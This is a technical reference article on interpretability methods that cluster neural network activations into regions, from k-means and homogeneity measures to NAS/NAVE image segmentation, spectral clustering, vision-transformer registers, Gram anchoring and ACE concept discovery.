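# Segmenting neural network activations into interpretable regions

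## What dividing activations into regions means, and what it assumes

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. People choose what the network's input and output numbers represent, such as the brightness of a pixel or the probability of a word. Training determines what the numbers in between represent, and interpretability research tries to work out what that is.

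One approach treats each activation of a layer with 500 units, or neurons, as a point in a space with 500 axes, called the layer's activation space. A researcher can then divide that space into regions and ask what each region represents. If a region held only activations from pictures of dogs, the researcher could replace each activation's 500 numbers with the word "dog". Whether that replacement is safe depends on how similar the points in the region are, and points can be similar in one respect and quite different in another.

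### Activations of an image and of a text

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) works through a photograph of a labrador retriever in GoogLeNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. An image network of this kind runs the same detectors at every position of the picture. The numbers in one layer therefore form a three-dimensional block, with two axes for the position and a third for the detector, or channel. Reading off all the channels at one position gives one activation, and the whole grid of them is the layer's feature map. At a position over the dog's ear, the channels that respond to floppy ears have high values. (GoogLeNet has several such channels, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears they respond to.)

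"Region" can mean either a set of positions in the feature map, such as those that cover the ear in a particular photograph, or a part of activation space, where activations from any photograph may fall.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes an activation for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually take the activation from the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. Since the layers mix in information from the preceding text, the same token gets different activations in different sentences. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a region in the model Llama-3.1-8B that centres on the token "National". Activations inside it vary with how the word is used. Some of the variation relates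 to leagues, football and hockey, and some to commissions, committees and Congress.

### Why regions, when there are neurons and directions

The single neuron is the obvious unit of explanation, and it works for some neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that respond to curves of a particular orientation, and gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. But the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers searched for images that excite it and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which shows that it isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. They make a network's wiring hard to read because a connection between two neurons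 with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible connections.

Much of the field has therefore moved from studying individual neurons to studying directions. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, represented as a fixed vector in activation space. On the common linear view, the further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

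In superposition, a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A network can do this by giving the concepts directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Olah and colleagues suggested that superposition causes polysemantic neurons, because when concepts are each spread over many neurons, each neuron helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Rumbelow (2026) points out in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this method assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features, that each feature is a direction, and that the number of features is whatever the researcher chose beforehand.

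Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, to see or control how the model's output changes. The usual method is to add a multiple of a direction to the activation. One can instead move the activation part of the way towards the centre of a region.

Researchers have not settled whether single neurons are poor units for interpretation. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, repeat the warning that superposition can undermine neuron-level explanations. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks (the parts that process each token separately) are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Roughly, this means that describing what the model computes takes no more neurons than SAE features. A sparse description can still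 include polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, but the finding weakens the assumption that researchers must stop using neurons as their units before they can understand anything.

The main argument for regions is that a direction has only one dimension and has the same meaning everywhere in activation space. Shafran and colleagues argue that concepts with several dimensions or a curved shape end up spread over many directions, and that the list of directions doesn't record which of them belong together. Regrouping them requires further assumptions. Concepts can also be local. The contrast between football leagues and congressional committees describes the activations of "National" well, but there is no reason to expect the same vector to mean the same thing among the activations of a comma.

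Goodfire, an interpretability company, addresses this without regions by grouping directions into blocks, so that one feature can have several dimensions. It reports that several methods built on this principle recover concept manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces along which a concept's value varies.

### k-means

The standard way to get regions out of a set of points is k-means clustering. Stanford NLP's *K-means*, a page of a textbook on information retrieval, describes it for documents, but the procedure is the same for activations:

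1. Choose a number of regions, K, and pick K of the activations at random as the starting centres.
2. Assign every activation to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the centroid of its region, the mean of the activations now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The quantity that the procedure lowers is the sum of the squared distances from each activation to its centroid. If $R_k$ is the set of activations in region $k$ and $\mu_k$ is their mean, this is

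$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x \in R_k} \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

Neither of the repeated steps can raise $E$. Step 2 assigns each activation to its nearest centre. Step 3 moves each centre to the mean of its group, which minimises the summed squared distance, because setting the derivative of $\sum \lVert v - x \rVert^2$ with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v$ equal to the average of the $x$. There are only finitely many ways to sort a finite set of activations into K groups, so the procedure must stop, provided it breaks ties consistently.

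However, k-means finds a local minimum, a partition that neither step can improve but that may not be the best one. A different random start may lead to a different partition. An activation far from all the others can also end up as the only member of its region. Stanford NLP lists the usual remedies, including running k-means from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest error.

The centroids divide the whole activation space, not just the sample. Any new activation belongs to the region of its nearest centroid, so the regions form a Voronoi partition, with flat boundaries halfway between neighbouring centroids. This method assumes that every activation belongs to exactly one region, however many concepts it represents, that straight-line distance is a good measure of similarity, and that a centroid can represent the members of its region. The last assumption is not obvious,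 because, as Rumbelow notes, the mean of a set of activations may not be an activation the model ever produces.

### Where the boundaries come from

In k-means, the boundaries depend on where the data lie. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, and the algorithm separates the dense clumps, if there are any. It doesn't use the network's later layers. The boundaries move if the researcher uses different inputs, even though the network is the same.

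Boundaries can also come from the network's own computation. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The surfaces where units switch between these two behaviors divide the space of inputs to the units into flat-sided cells, or polytopes. Within each polytope, the network computes a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant). These boundaries depend only on the weights, not on data. Two activations in the same polytope can still lead to quite different outputs, because an affine function may be steep.

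The remaining possibility is to draw boundaries where the output changes. A researcher shifts an activation slightly, runs the rest of the network, and looks for stable regions, where small shifts barely alter the output. Finding these regions takes many runs of the model, and the researcher has to choose a threshold for what counts as "barely".

These three ways of drawing boundaries may not agree. A cluster of data may lie on both sides of a surface where many ReLU units switch on or off, and the output may or may not change noticeably across that surface.

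### Three senses of "alike"

The word homogeneity covers three properties that the literature does not always keep apart. The labels used for them here are this reference's own.

A region is homogeneous in value if its activations lie close together, so that one point can stand for them all. The error $E$ measures this. Researchers often report it as the share of variance explained, which is the proportion by which $E$ falls when many centroids replace the single mean of all the data. Coherence is a better measure if only the angle between activations is supposed to matter, not their length. To compute it, Rumbelow subtracts a common centre from every activation, scales the results to length one, and takes the length of their average within each region. Coherence is 1 when all members point the same way and falls as they spread out.

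A region is homogeneous in meaning if the inputs behind its activations share a property that people can name. Measuring this requires labels. One measure is purity, which Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* defines as the fraction of points that carry the most common label in their region. In the textbook's example, 17 points fall into three clusters whose most common labels cover 5, 4 and 3 points, so purity is 12/17, or about 0.71.

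Purity reaches 1 if every point has its own region, so a high value means little when there are many small regions. It also depends on which labels researchers choose. A region that mixes photographs of cats and dogs may be perfectly pure if the labels are "indoor" and "outdoor" instead.

Finally, a region has homogeneity in effect if all its activations affect the rest of the network in the same way. The natural test is to replace an activation with its region's centroid, run the rest of the network, and compare the outputs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes a related point about groupings within a single image, arguing that every grouping loses information and that the purpose should decide which information to keep. The groups should reproduce the activations if the purpose is to show what the network detected, or the gradients if it is to show what would change the network's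 behaviour. Gradients are the rates at which the output responds to small changes in each activation.

### Four points

The three properties don't always occur together, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer has two units, and four pictures produce the activations (0,0), (0,2), (10,0) and (10,2).

With a single region, the centroid is (5,1). Each point lies at a squared distance of 25 + 1 = 26 from it, so the total error is 104. With two regions, the best partition groups the two left points together and the two right points together. The centroids are (0,1) and (10,1), each point lies at distance 1 from its centroid, and the total error is 4. Two centroids thus explain 100/104 of the variance, or 96%, which is an excellent summary by the standard of value.

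Now suppose the second coordinate separates cats from dogs, with a value of 0 for both cat pictures and 2 for both dog pictures. Each region then contains one cat and one dog, so purity is 50%, the lowest value possible with two labels. If the first coordinate separates indoor from outdoor pictures, the same regions have 100% purity for that distinction.

K-means can also settle on another partition. If the random start picks (0,0) and (0,2) as centres, the cats go to one and the dogs to the other, the centroids move to (5,0) and (5,2), and the procedure stops because every point is nearest to its own centroid. The error is 100, so this partition explains only 4% of the variance, yet its purity for cats and dogs is 100%. A researcher who follows the usual advice to keep the run with the lowest error will discard it.

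Homogeneity in effect depends on what the next layer reads. Take the left and right regions again, and replace each activation with its centroid:

| Activation | Animal | Centroid | First coordinate, before and after | Second coordinate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | cat | (0,1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (0,2) | dog | (0,1) | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| (10,0) | cat | (10,1) | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| (10,2) | dog | (10,1) | 10, 10 | 2, 1 |

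If the next layer reads only the first coordinate, the replacement changes nothing, and the regions are perfectly homogeneous in effect. If it reads only the second, it receives the same number for all four pictures and can no longer distinguish cats from dogs. More generally, the output of a unit that computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ shifts by $w_2$ in one direction or the other, and bounding the error $E$ does not bound $w_2$.

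If the next layer is a ReLU unit that computes the larger of 0 and $x_2 - 1$, the replacement changes its output only for dogs. The unit normally outputs 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, but it outputs 0 at both centroids, so after the replacement the rest of the network receives the cat value for every picture. The k-means boundary comes from the data and is the vertical line $x_1 = 5$, whereas the unit's boundary comes from the computation and is the horizontal line $x_2 = 1$, which passes through both centroids.

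Even the 96% depends on the scale of the axes. If we multiply the second coordinate by ten and divide the next layer's weight on it by ten, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the left-right partition now has an error of 400 and the cat-dog partition has an error of 100, so the best k-means partition now separates cats from dogs. This happens because k-means relies on distances between activations, which don't account for how strongly the next layer weights each coordinate.

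The example with four invented points shows only that the three properties can diverge. Shafran and colleagues report what looks like a similar case in a trained model, Gemma-2-2B. They describe each activation as the centroid of its region plus an offset within the region. To test which of these components carry particular information, they intervene on them and check whether the model's answers change as they should. The centroids were enough for the continent, language or country associated with a named entity: accuracy was 86%, 64% and 59% with centroids alone, and 86%, 64% and 60% with the offsets included. On multiple-choice questions, where the model has to keep track of the position of the right answer, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the offsets. The regions were therefore close to homogeneous in effect for facts about geography, but far from homogeneous for the position of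 an answer.

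## Clustering the positions of an image's feature map

A clustering algorithm can group the positions of a feature map by the similarity of their vectors, for example putting a dog's ears in one group and the grass in another. If we colour each position by its group and lay the colours over the photograph, the result looks like an outline drawing of the scene, although neither the network nor the algorithm needs to have been given any outlines. The coloured areas follow objects to the extent that positions on the same object have similar vectors and positions on neighbouring objects have different ones. Trained networks have this property, called spatial homogeneity, only partly.

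### From a photograph to a coloured map

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, introduced a method called Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS). A superpixel is a patch of adjoining pixels that a program treats as one unit. In *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024), the same three researchers apply nearly the same steps to encoders, the part of a network before the final classifier, under the name NAVE (Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations). The steps are:

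1. Run the image through the network without changing any weights, and keep the feature maps of a few chosen blocks of layers.
2. Enlarge the coarser grids to match the finest one, by interpolating between their vectors.
3. At each position, scale each block's vector to length one and then divide it by roughly the number of channels in that block.
4. Join the vectors from the different blocks into one long vector per position.
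5. Cluster the long vectors with k-means, often with K = 5, and colour each position by its cluster.

The purpose of step 3 is to balance blocks that have different numbers of channels. But scaling to length one already does this, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$ however many channels they have. With the extra division, the squared distance between positions $p$ and $q$ becomes, up to a constant factor,

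$$\sum_b \frac{2 - 2\cos\theta_b(p,q)}{(1+C_b)^2},$$

where $C_b$ is the number of channels in block $b$ and $\theta_b(p,q)$ is the angle between that block's vectors at the two positions. The last three blocks of ResNet34, a common convolutional network, have 128, 256 and 512 channels. The same angle therefore counts about sixteen times as much in the shallowest of these blocks as in the deepest, and the map leans towards the shallow one.

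An experiment with NAVE is consistent with this. Boubekki and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was how much of the picture each cluster covers. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clusters from the last three blocks of a ResNet50 gave 86.2% accuracy with both operations and 90.2% with only the scaling to length one. The choice changed the score for locating objects by about one point.

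The map also changes from run to run, since k-means starts at random. When Boubekki and colleagues overlaid ten NAS maps of the same picture, the borders shifted but an average segmentation was visible. Hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar groups step by step, produces the same result every time but is much slower.

### Encoded alike is not the same as important

A cluster map shows which parts of an image the network encodes similarly, but not which parts drove the prediction, because the clustering doesn't use the classifier. Retraining the classifier to give the opposite answers would leave the map unchanged as long as the encoder stayed fixed.

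An object may lack its own segment just because the number of clusters, K, was small. In one STL-10 photograph of a person beside a car, NAS with five clusters put the person in the same group as the wheels. STL-10 has no class for people, so Boubekki and colleagues infer that the person is less relevant to the network than the wheels. But another run with the same settings divided the photograph differently, and with ten clusters the person got a separate segment.

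In another experiment, they hid segments one by one, in an order chosen to keep the network's score for the right class as high as possible. For a photograph of a bird, this meant hiding the bird first. The network still recognised it, apparently from the bird-shaped hole in the background.

Can the map be extended to show importance? Many convolutional classifiers average the last block's vectors over all $R$ positions and then take the dot product of this average with a weight vector $c_j$ for each class $j$. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-Hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, use the fact that these two operations can change places. If $h_r$ is the vector at position $r$, and we leave out constant terms, the score for class $j$ is

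$$y_j = \Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r\Big)\cdot c_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r \cdot c_j .$$

Each position thus makes its own contribution to the score. The method defines the importance of a position as $h_r \cdot c_j / \lVert c_j \rVert^2$, enlarges this coarse map to the grid of a shallower block, and averages it within each k-means segment, so every position in a segment gets the same importance. This assumes, without testing, that all positions in a segment affect the score in the same way. If half of a segment raises the score and the other half lowers it by the same amount, the segment appears unimportant.

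If we replace every vector in the last block with the centroid of its segment in that picture, the sum over each segment stays the same, and so does the average. By the equation, the class scores don't change either. This holds for any partition, even a random one, so the replacement can't test whether the segments are meaningful. A useful test would have to replace vectors earlier, where non-linear layers still follow.

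Boubekki and Clemmensen also made the clusters do the classifying. They ran k-means separately on each class's training images, pooled the centroids, and assigned each new picture to the class whose centroids claimed the most positions. With a ResNet34, the results were:

| Dataset | Original network | Clusters from last block | Clusters from last three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
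| STL-10 | 86.1% | 85.5% | 77.9% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 79.1% | 75.2% | 52.8% |

Clusters of last-block vectors keep most of the information about class. The joined vectors give more detailed maps, but much of the distinction between bird species is obscured by differences that matter less to the classifier. This would be expected if the shallow blocks have the most weight in the joined vectors.

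NAVE's most practical use so far is finding shortcuts. Boubekki and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one hospital. In one version of the training data, they put a small black box at a random place on every negative image, so that a network could learn to look for the box. When a network trained this way received an X-ray with a box, one cluster spread over an area far larger than the box, while the lung segments stayed mostly intact. For networks trained without boxes, adding a box changed the map of one X-ray but not that of another.

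The example includes only two X-rays, so it is an illustration rather than a measured detection rate. Such a map is still useful here, because a huge segment around a tiny mark is a reason to check the training data. The map alone could not have shown that the box influenced the diagnosis.

### Do the segments match objects?

Boubekki and colleagues used NAS to clean up saliency maps, which assign each pixel an importance for the prediction, by averaging the importance within each segment. The usual score for locating an object is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. On the bird photographs, with a ResNet18 and a saliency method called Grad-CAM++, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 70% rose from 9.9% to 31.0%. Segments from SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups pixels by colour and location without using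 the network, added only 1.1 percentage points.

The scores did not improve in every case. The paper describes the improvement at the 70% threshold as consistent across architectures, but the score for the LRP method on the VGG16 network fell by 8.2 points. At the easier 30% threshold, the score for Grad-CAM++ fell by 3 points.

To evaluate NAVE, the researchers counted how often a segment's box had an IoU above 50% with the true box. On PASCAL VOC 2007, NAVE scored 63.5% using the last two blocks of a ResNet50, while SLIC scored 43.1%. However, the researchers chose whichever segment overlapped the true box best, and they acknowledge that this overestimates performance. LOST selects an object without using the true box, so NAVE's narrow lead over it is little evidence that NAVE locates objects better.

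An untrained network with random weights is a better baseline. The next table gives the VOC 2007 scores for small vision transformers (ViT-S), which split the image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. DINO and its successor DINOv2 are methods for training without labels. The outer box encloses the whole segment, and the inner box is a smaller one around the segment's median position.

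| Training | K = 3, inner box | K = 5, inner box | K = 5, outer box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 52.6 | 45.2 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet labels | 62.0 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| DINO | 58.6 | 63.1 | 74.3 |
| DINOv2 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

Training clearly helps, but an untrained network comes surprisingly close to DINO, within six points at K = 3. There is no good evidence that training on labels produces better segments. The network trained on labels leads DINO by 5.6 points with inner boxes at K = 5, but by only 0.6 with outer boxes.

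The training pictures seem to matter more than the labels. A network trained only on STL-10 scored 44.2 and one trained only on chest X-rays scored 42.8, no better than the untrained network. ViT-B, a larger transformer trained on ImageNet labels, scored only 44.1. Boubekki and colleagues hypothesize that ViT-B splits objects into small pieces because it has so many parameters.

In another test, on photographs from the COCO dataset, they gave each segment the label that fitted it best. This put 76.3% of pixels in the right class with clusters from the last block and 93.5% with clusters from the last three. The second figure has the same weakness as purity, because shallower blocks produce smaller segments, and a small enough segment nearly always lies within one object.

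### Spectral clustering across all layers

Choosing the layers is difficult because nobody knows in advance which ones hold the information. Zhang, Yunis and Maire avoid the choice in *Deciphering ‘What’ and ‘Where’ Visual Pathways* by using all of them. Their method adapts spectral clustering, which starts from a graph of similarities rather than from the vectors themselves.

Each position is a node in the graph, and the number $A_{ij} \ge 0$ gives the strength of the tie between positions $i$ and $j$. Spectral clustering gives each position a number $x_i$ so that strongly tied positions receive similar numbers, which means keeping

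$$\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

small. Giving every position the same number would make the sum zero, so an extra condition rules this out.

Suppose four positions lie in a row, with ties of strength 1 between the first two and between the last two, and a tie of strength 0.1 between the middle two. Assigning them the numbers 1, 1, −1, −1 gives a penalty of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, because only the weak tie joins positions with different numbers. The numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 differ across all three ties and give a penalty of 8.4. The assignment with the lower penalty splits the row at the weak tie.

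In general, the best numbers to assign to the positions are solutions $x$ of $(D - A)x = \lambda D x$ with small $\lambda$, where $A$ holds the strength of the tie between each pair of positions and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each position's total tie strength. Several such solutions give each position a short list of coordinates, which k-means uses to group the positions into regions.

Spectral clustering can group positions with quite different vectors if a chain of similar neighbours connects them. For example, k-means may split a wall that passes gradually from sunlight into shadow, because the vectors at its two ends may differ a lot, whereas spectral clustering can keep the wall whole. A region can therefore follow an object even when the vectors vary across it, but its centroid may then be a poor summary.

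Zhang and colleagues take their similarities from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each position computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The better one position's query matches another's key, the more of the second position's value flows to the first. For a single image, they set the similarity between positions $i$ and $j$ to $A_{ij} = \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$, where $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$ and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. This gives one graph for each attention head, a unit that computes its own queries and keys. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, yields 128 graphs per run, from 16 layers with 8 heads each.

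They then look for one set of coordinates $X$ that suits all the graphs as well as possible:

$$\max_X \; \operatorname{mean}_{A}\left[\, g(X)^\top D_A^{-1} A\, g(X) \,\right] \quad \text{with } X^\top X = I .$$

Here $g$ resizes the coordinates to the grid of each layer. Multiplying by $D_A^{-1}A$ replaces each position's coordinates with a weighted average of the coordinates of the positions it is connected to, so the objective is high when this averaging changes the coordinates little. The exact problem is too large to solve directly, so the method uses gradient descent and relaxes the condition on $X$ to a penalty.

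On the 1,449 validation photographs of PASCAL VOC, they gave each region the label it overlapped most and computed the mean IoU between regions and labels. CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, scored 0.57 with k-means on its final vectors and 0.78 with their method. MAE, trained to fill in missing patches, rose from 0.48 to 0.74. DINO gained little, from 0.74 to 0.78, and Stable Diffusion did best with 0.82. The final layers of CLIP and MAE are thus not very homogeneous in space, even though their attention layers contain good information about where objects are. Using every layer is convenient but not optimal. In a test on 200 images with Stable Diffusion, all layers together scored 0.75, and the layers of its second half alone scored 0.80.

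### Borders, grids and positions

A vector depends on more of the picture than the pixels beneath it. In a convolutional network, each layer combines small neighbourhoods of the previous one, so the area that can influence a vector, its receptive field, grows with depth. The vector at a position on the grass beside the dog therefore contains some information about the dog. NAS maps from the shallowest layers follow edges closely but group positions by colour and brightness, while maps from deeper layers are more abstract and less detailed.

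On VOC 2007, NAVE scored 59.7% with only the last block of the ResNet50, 63.5% with the last two and 60.5% with the last three, which suggests that two blocks are a good compromise. Box overlap is a coarse measure for this comparison, though, because a border that is wrong by a few pixels hardly changes it.

The size of the grid limits the precision of the segments. A standard ResNet turns a picture 224 pixels wide into a last-block grid of 7 × 7, so neighbouring vectors are 32 pixels apart. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches has a grid of 14 × 14. When NAS or NAVE enlarges such a grid, the added vectors are mixtures of their neighbours that the network never computed. The smooth border between dog and grass falls where the mixture becomes closer to the grass centroid, which may not be where the dog ends. With many clusters, the mixtures may form a separate segment along the border.

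The vectors can also contain information about position, so two patches of the same sky would differ because one is on the left and the other on the right. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each position's coordinates. Its mean squared error was 3.2 when it used DINO's final vectors, compared with 72.0 when it used only the true object labels. K-means on the same DINO vectors still gave good regions. Position information needn't spoil the clusters, because a linear model can predict position even if position accounts for only a small part of the distance between vectors.

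Spatial location can dominate other similarities, however. When the researchers built graphs from Stable Diffusion's vectors across many images, the regions differed greatly depending on which vectors they compared. Ties between queries and keys grouped positions largely by location, for instance into left and right parts of a street, while ties between values grouped them by content. On COCO-Stuff, which has 27 broad categories, the value graph reached a mean IoU of 25.4% and the query-key graph 12.4%. The coordinate error was 43.1 for the value graph and 19.5 for the query-key graph.

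### Background tokens that describe the whole picture

Large vision transformers violate spatial homogeneity most clearly. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that most output vectors of the largest DINOv2 model had a norm, or length, below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm vectors appear mostly in plain background areas, where neighbouring patches look similar.

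High-norm tokens contain little information about their own patch. A linear model could find the right grid position for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. But a classifier given a single token from a photograph identified the bird species 84.9% of the time from a high-norm token and 18.6% from a normal one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses tokens with redundant content to store information about the whole image. The vector for a patch of empty sky can therefore contain mostly information about the bird.

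A few very long vectors contribute so much to the squared error that k-means is likely to give them their own cluster. Scaling every vector to length one, as NAVE does, removes the difference in length, but these vectors still point in directions that have little to do with the sky.

The remedy, proposed in 2023, was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The network learns to use them for storage, and the user discards them at the end. With four registers, the high-norm tokens disappeared. Registers raised the share of objects that LOST located on VOC 2007 with a ViT-L DINOv2 model from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on captions, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

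NAVE's experiments are a poor test of whether registers matter, because they used two models that lack the artifacts registers are meant to remove. Adding registers changed the VOC 2007 score from 66.0 to 66.5 for DINOv2 ViT-S and from 63.8 to 65.7 for ViT-B, and Boubekki and colleagues concluded that the artifacts affect the background and leave objects intact. But Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes they compared, from ViT-L upwards. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports clean feature maps in DINOv2's ViT-S and ViT-B.

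The NAVE maps contain some odd background segments in these small models, both with and without registers. Artifact tokens may be the cause. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that these tokens can also have low norms, and a search for unusually long vectors would miss the low-norm ones.

Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed most of the original findings but showed that model size alone doesn't determine whether high-norm tokens appear, since small models of other families, such as OpenCLIP's ViT-B, have them. They also found that the tokens' role depends on the architecture. In Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to windows, high-norm tokens were slightly better than normal ones for reconstructing the pixels of their patch.

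Registers require training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids this by finding the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and editing their activations while the model runs.

### Gram anchoring

Registers don't guarantee spatial homogeneity. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters and four registers. Its token norms stayed stable throughout training, but its segmentation performance declined after about 200,000 steps. The vectors of unrelated patches became more similar, and patch vectors in general drifted towards the vector that summarises the whole image.

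The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier version of itself. Take the $P$ patch vectors of an image, scale them to length one and stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ then holds the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. Training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the current network's similarities ($S$) and the earlier version's ($G$). The vectors themselves may move freely as long as their similarities stay the same.

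This happens to preserve exactly the information k-means uses. The k-means error of a region with $n$ members is the sum of squared distances over all its pairs, divided by $n$. For unit vectors, each squared distance is $2 - 2x_i \cdot x_j$, so the Gram matrix alone determines which partition is best.

Gram anchoring raised the mean IoU of a linear model on the patch vectors from 50.3 to 53.6 on the segmentation dataset ADE20k, and to 55.7 when the earlier network processed the images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. *DINOv3* also reports scores for TokenCut, a spectral method that locates one object per picture. On VOC 2007, TokenCut found 61.1% of objects with the small original DINO, 55.6% with DINOv2 with registers, and 66.1% with DINOv3. The models also differ in size and training data, so these differences can't be attributed to Gram anchoring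 alone.

DINOv3 also has a few channels with very large values at every patch. These constant values cancel out in plain squared distances. But when a method scales vectors to length one, they make all the vectors of a layer nearly parallel, so the layer has little effect on the clustering when joined with others. *DINOv3* recommends applying the network's final normalisation layer first, which shrinks these channels.

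Later papers build on this idea. *HERO* (2026) uses Gram anchoring to train a model for microscope images of tissue. *GramLoop* (2026) refines DINOv3's features while the model runs, with no training, and uses changes in patch similarity to decide where to refine them.

The benefits aren't uniform. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant that takes its target similarities from a DINO model. This made patches much easier to match across different views of a scene in a ViT-B, but not consistently in the larger ViT-L, where it did make the patches' appearance easier to recover from the deep layers. The penalty only compares patches within one view, so it can keep a dog's ear distinct from the grass without ensuring that the same ear has a similar vector in another photograph.

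## Grouping image patches from many images into shared concepts

A map of one image can show that a network encodes a dog's two ears similarly, but not that it encodes ears similarly across a thousand images. K-means is run separately on each image, so the third cluster in one doesn't correspond to the third in another. To find recurring concepts, researchers pool activations from many images and cluster them together. Each region of activation space then has a set of image patches, which people inspect to guess what the region represents.

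### ACE

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which looks for the concepts behind one class at a time. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, a successor to GoogLeNet. The steps are:

1. Take 50 training images of the class and cut each one with SLIC three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse cuts tend to capture objects and the fine ones textures.
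2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, with grey around it, run it through the network and record its activation in a late layer.
3. Cluster these activations with k-means, with K = 25.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centroid, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
5. Score how important each remaining cluster is for the class.

The last step uses an existing score called TCAV. A linear classifier learns to separate the cluster's activations from those of random images, and the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary serves as the concept's direction. If $h(a)$ is the class score that the rest of the network computes from activation $a$, then

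$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class images with } \nabla h(a)\cdot v > 0}{\text{number of class images}} .$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of images whose class score would rise if their activation moved slightly towards the concept. It ignores the size of the rise, so a concept that raises the class score slightly for every image gets 1, while one that raises it a lot for half of them gets 0.5. It also replaces the region with a direction, so it can't show whether the region's members all have the same effect. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the direction faster and reports, based on example pictures, that ACE still finds suitable concepts, but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

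For police vans, the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. ACE also returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, and the researchers couldn't say whether the network represents these differently or the clusters should be merged.

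Thirty people took part in tests of whether the clusters make sense. They correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

These results are impressive, but they apply only to the core of each cluster. Segmenting 50 images three times gives about 7,250 segments, an average of 290 per cluster, and ACE keeps at most 40 per cluster. At least 86% of the segments are therefore missing from the concepts that people judged. The test shows that activations near a centroid are similar in meaning, but not whether those in the rest of the region are.

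### Cutting before consulting the network

SLIC doesn't use the network, so a segment may split something that the network treats as a unit. The second step causes a more serious problem, because it gives the network images unlike those it was trained on. Inception-V3 learned from photographs in which a tyre fills a small part of the frame, with a van above it and a road below, but ACE gives it a large tyre, perhaps stretched, surrounded by grey.

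The resulting activation may reflect the grey border as well as the tyre, and segments may cluster together because they have similar outlines. The cluster may even lie in a part of activation space that the network never uses when it processes an image of a whole van. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best for networks that tolerate changes of scale and aspect ratio. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids filled-in segments because the filling can create artifacts.

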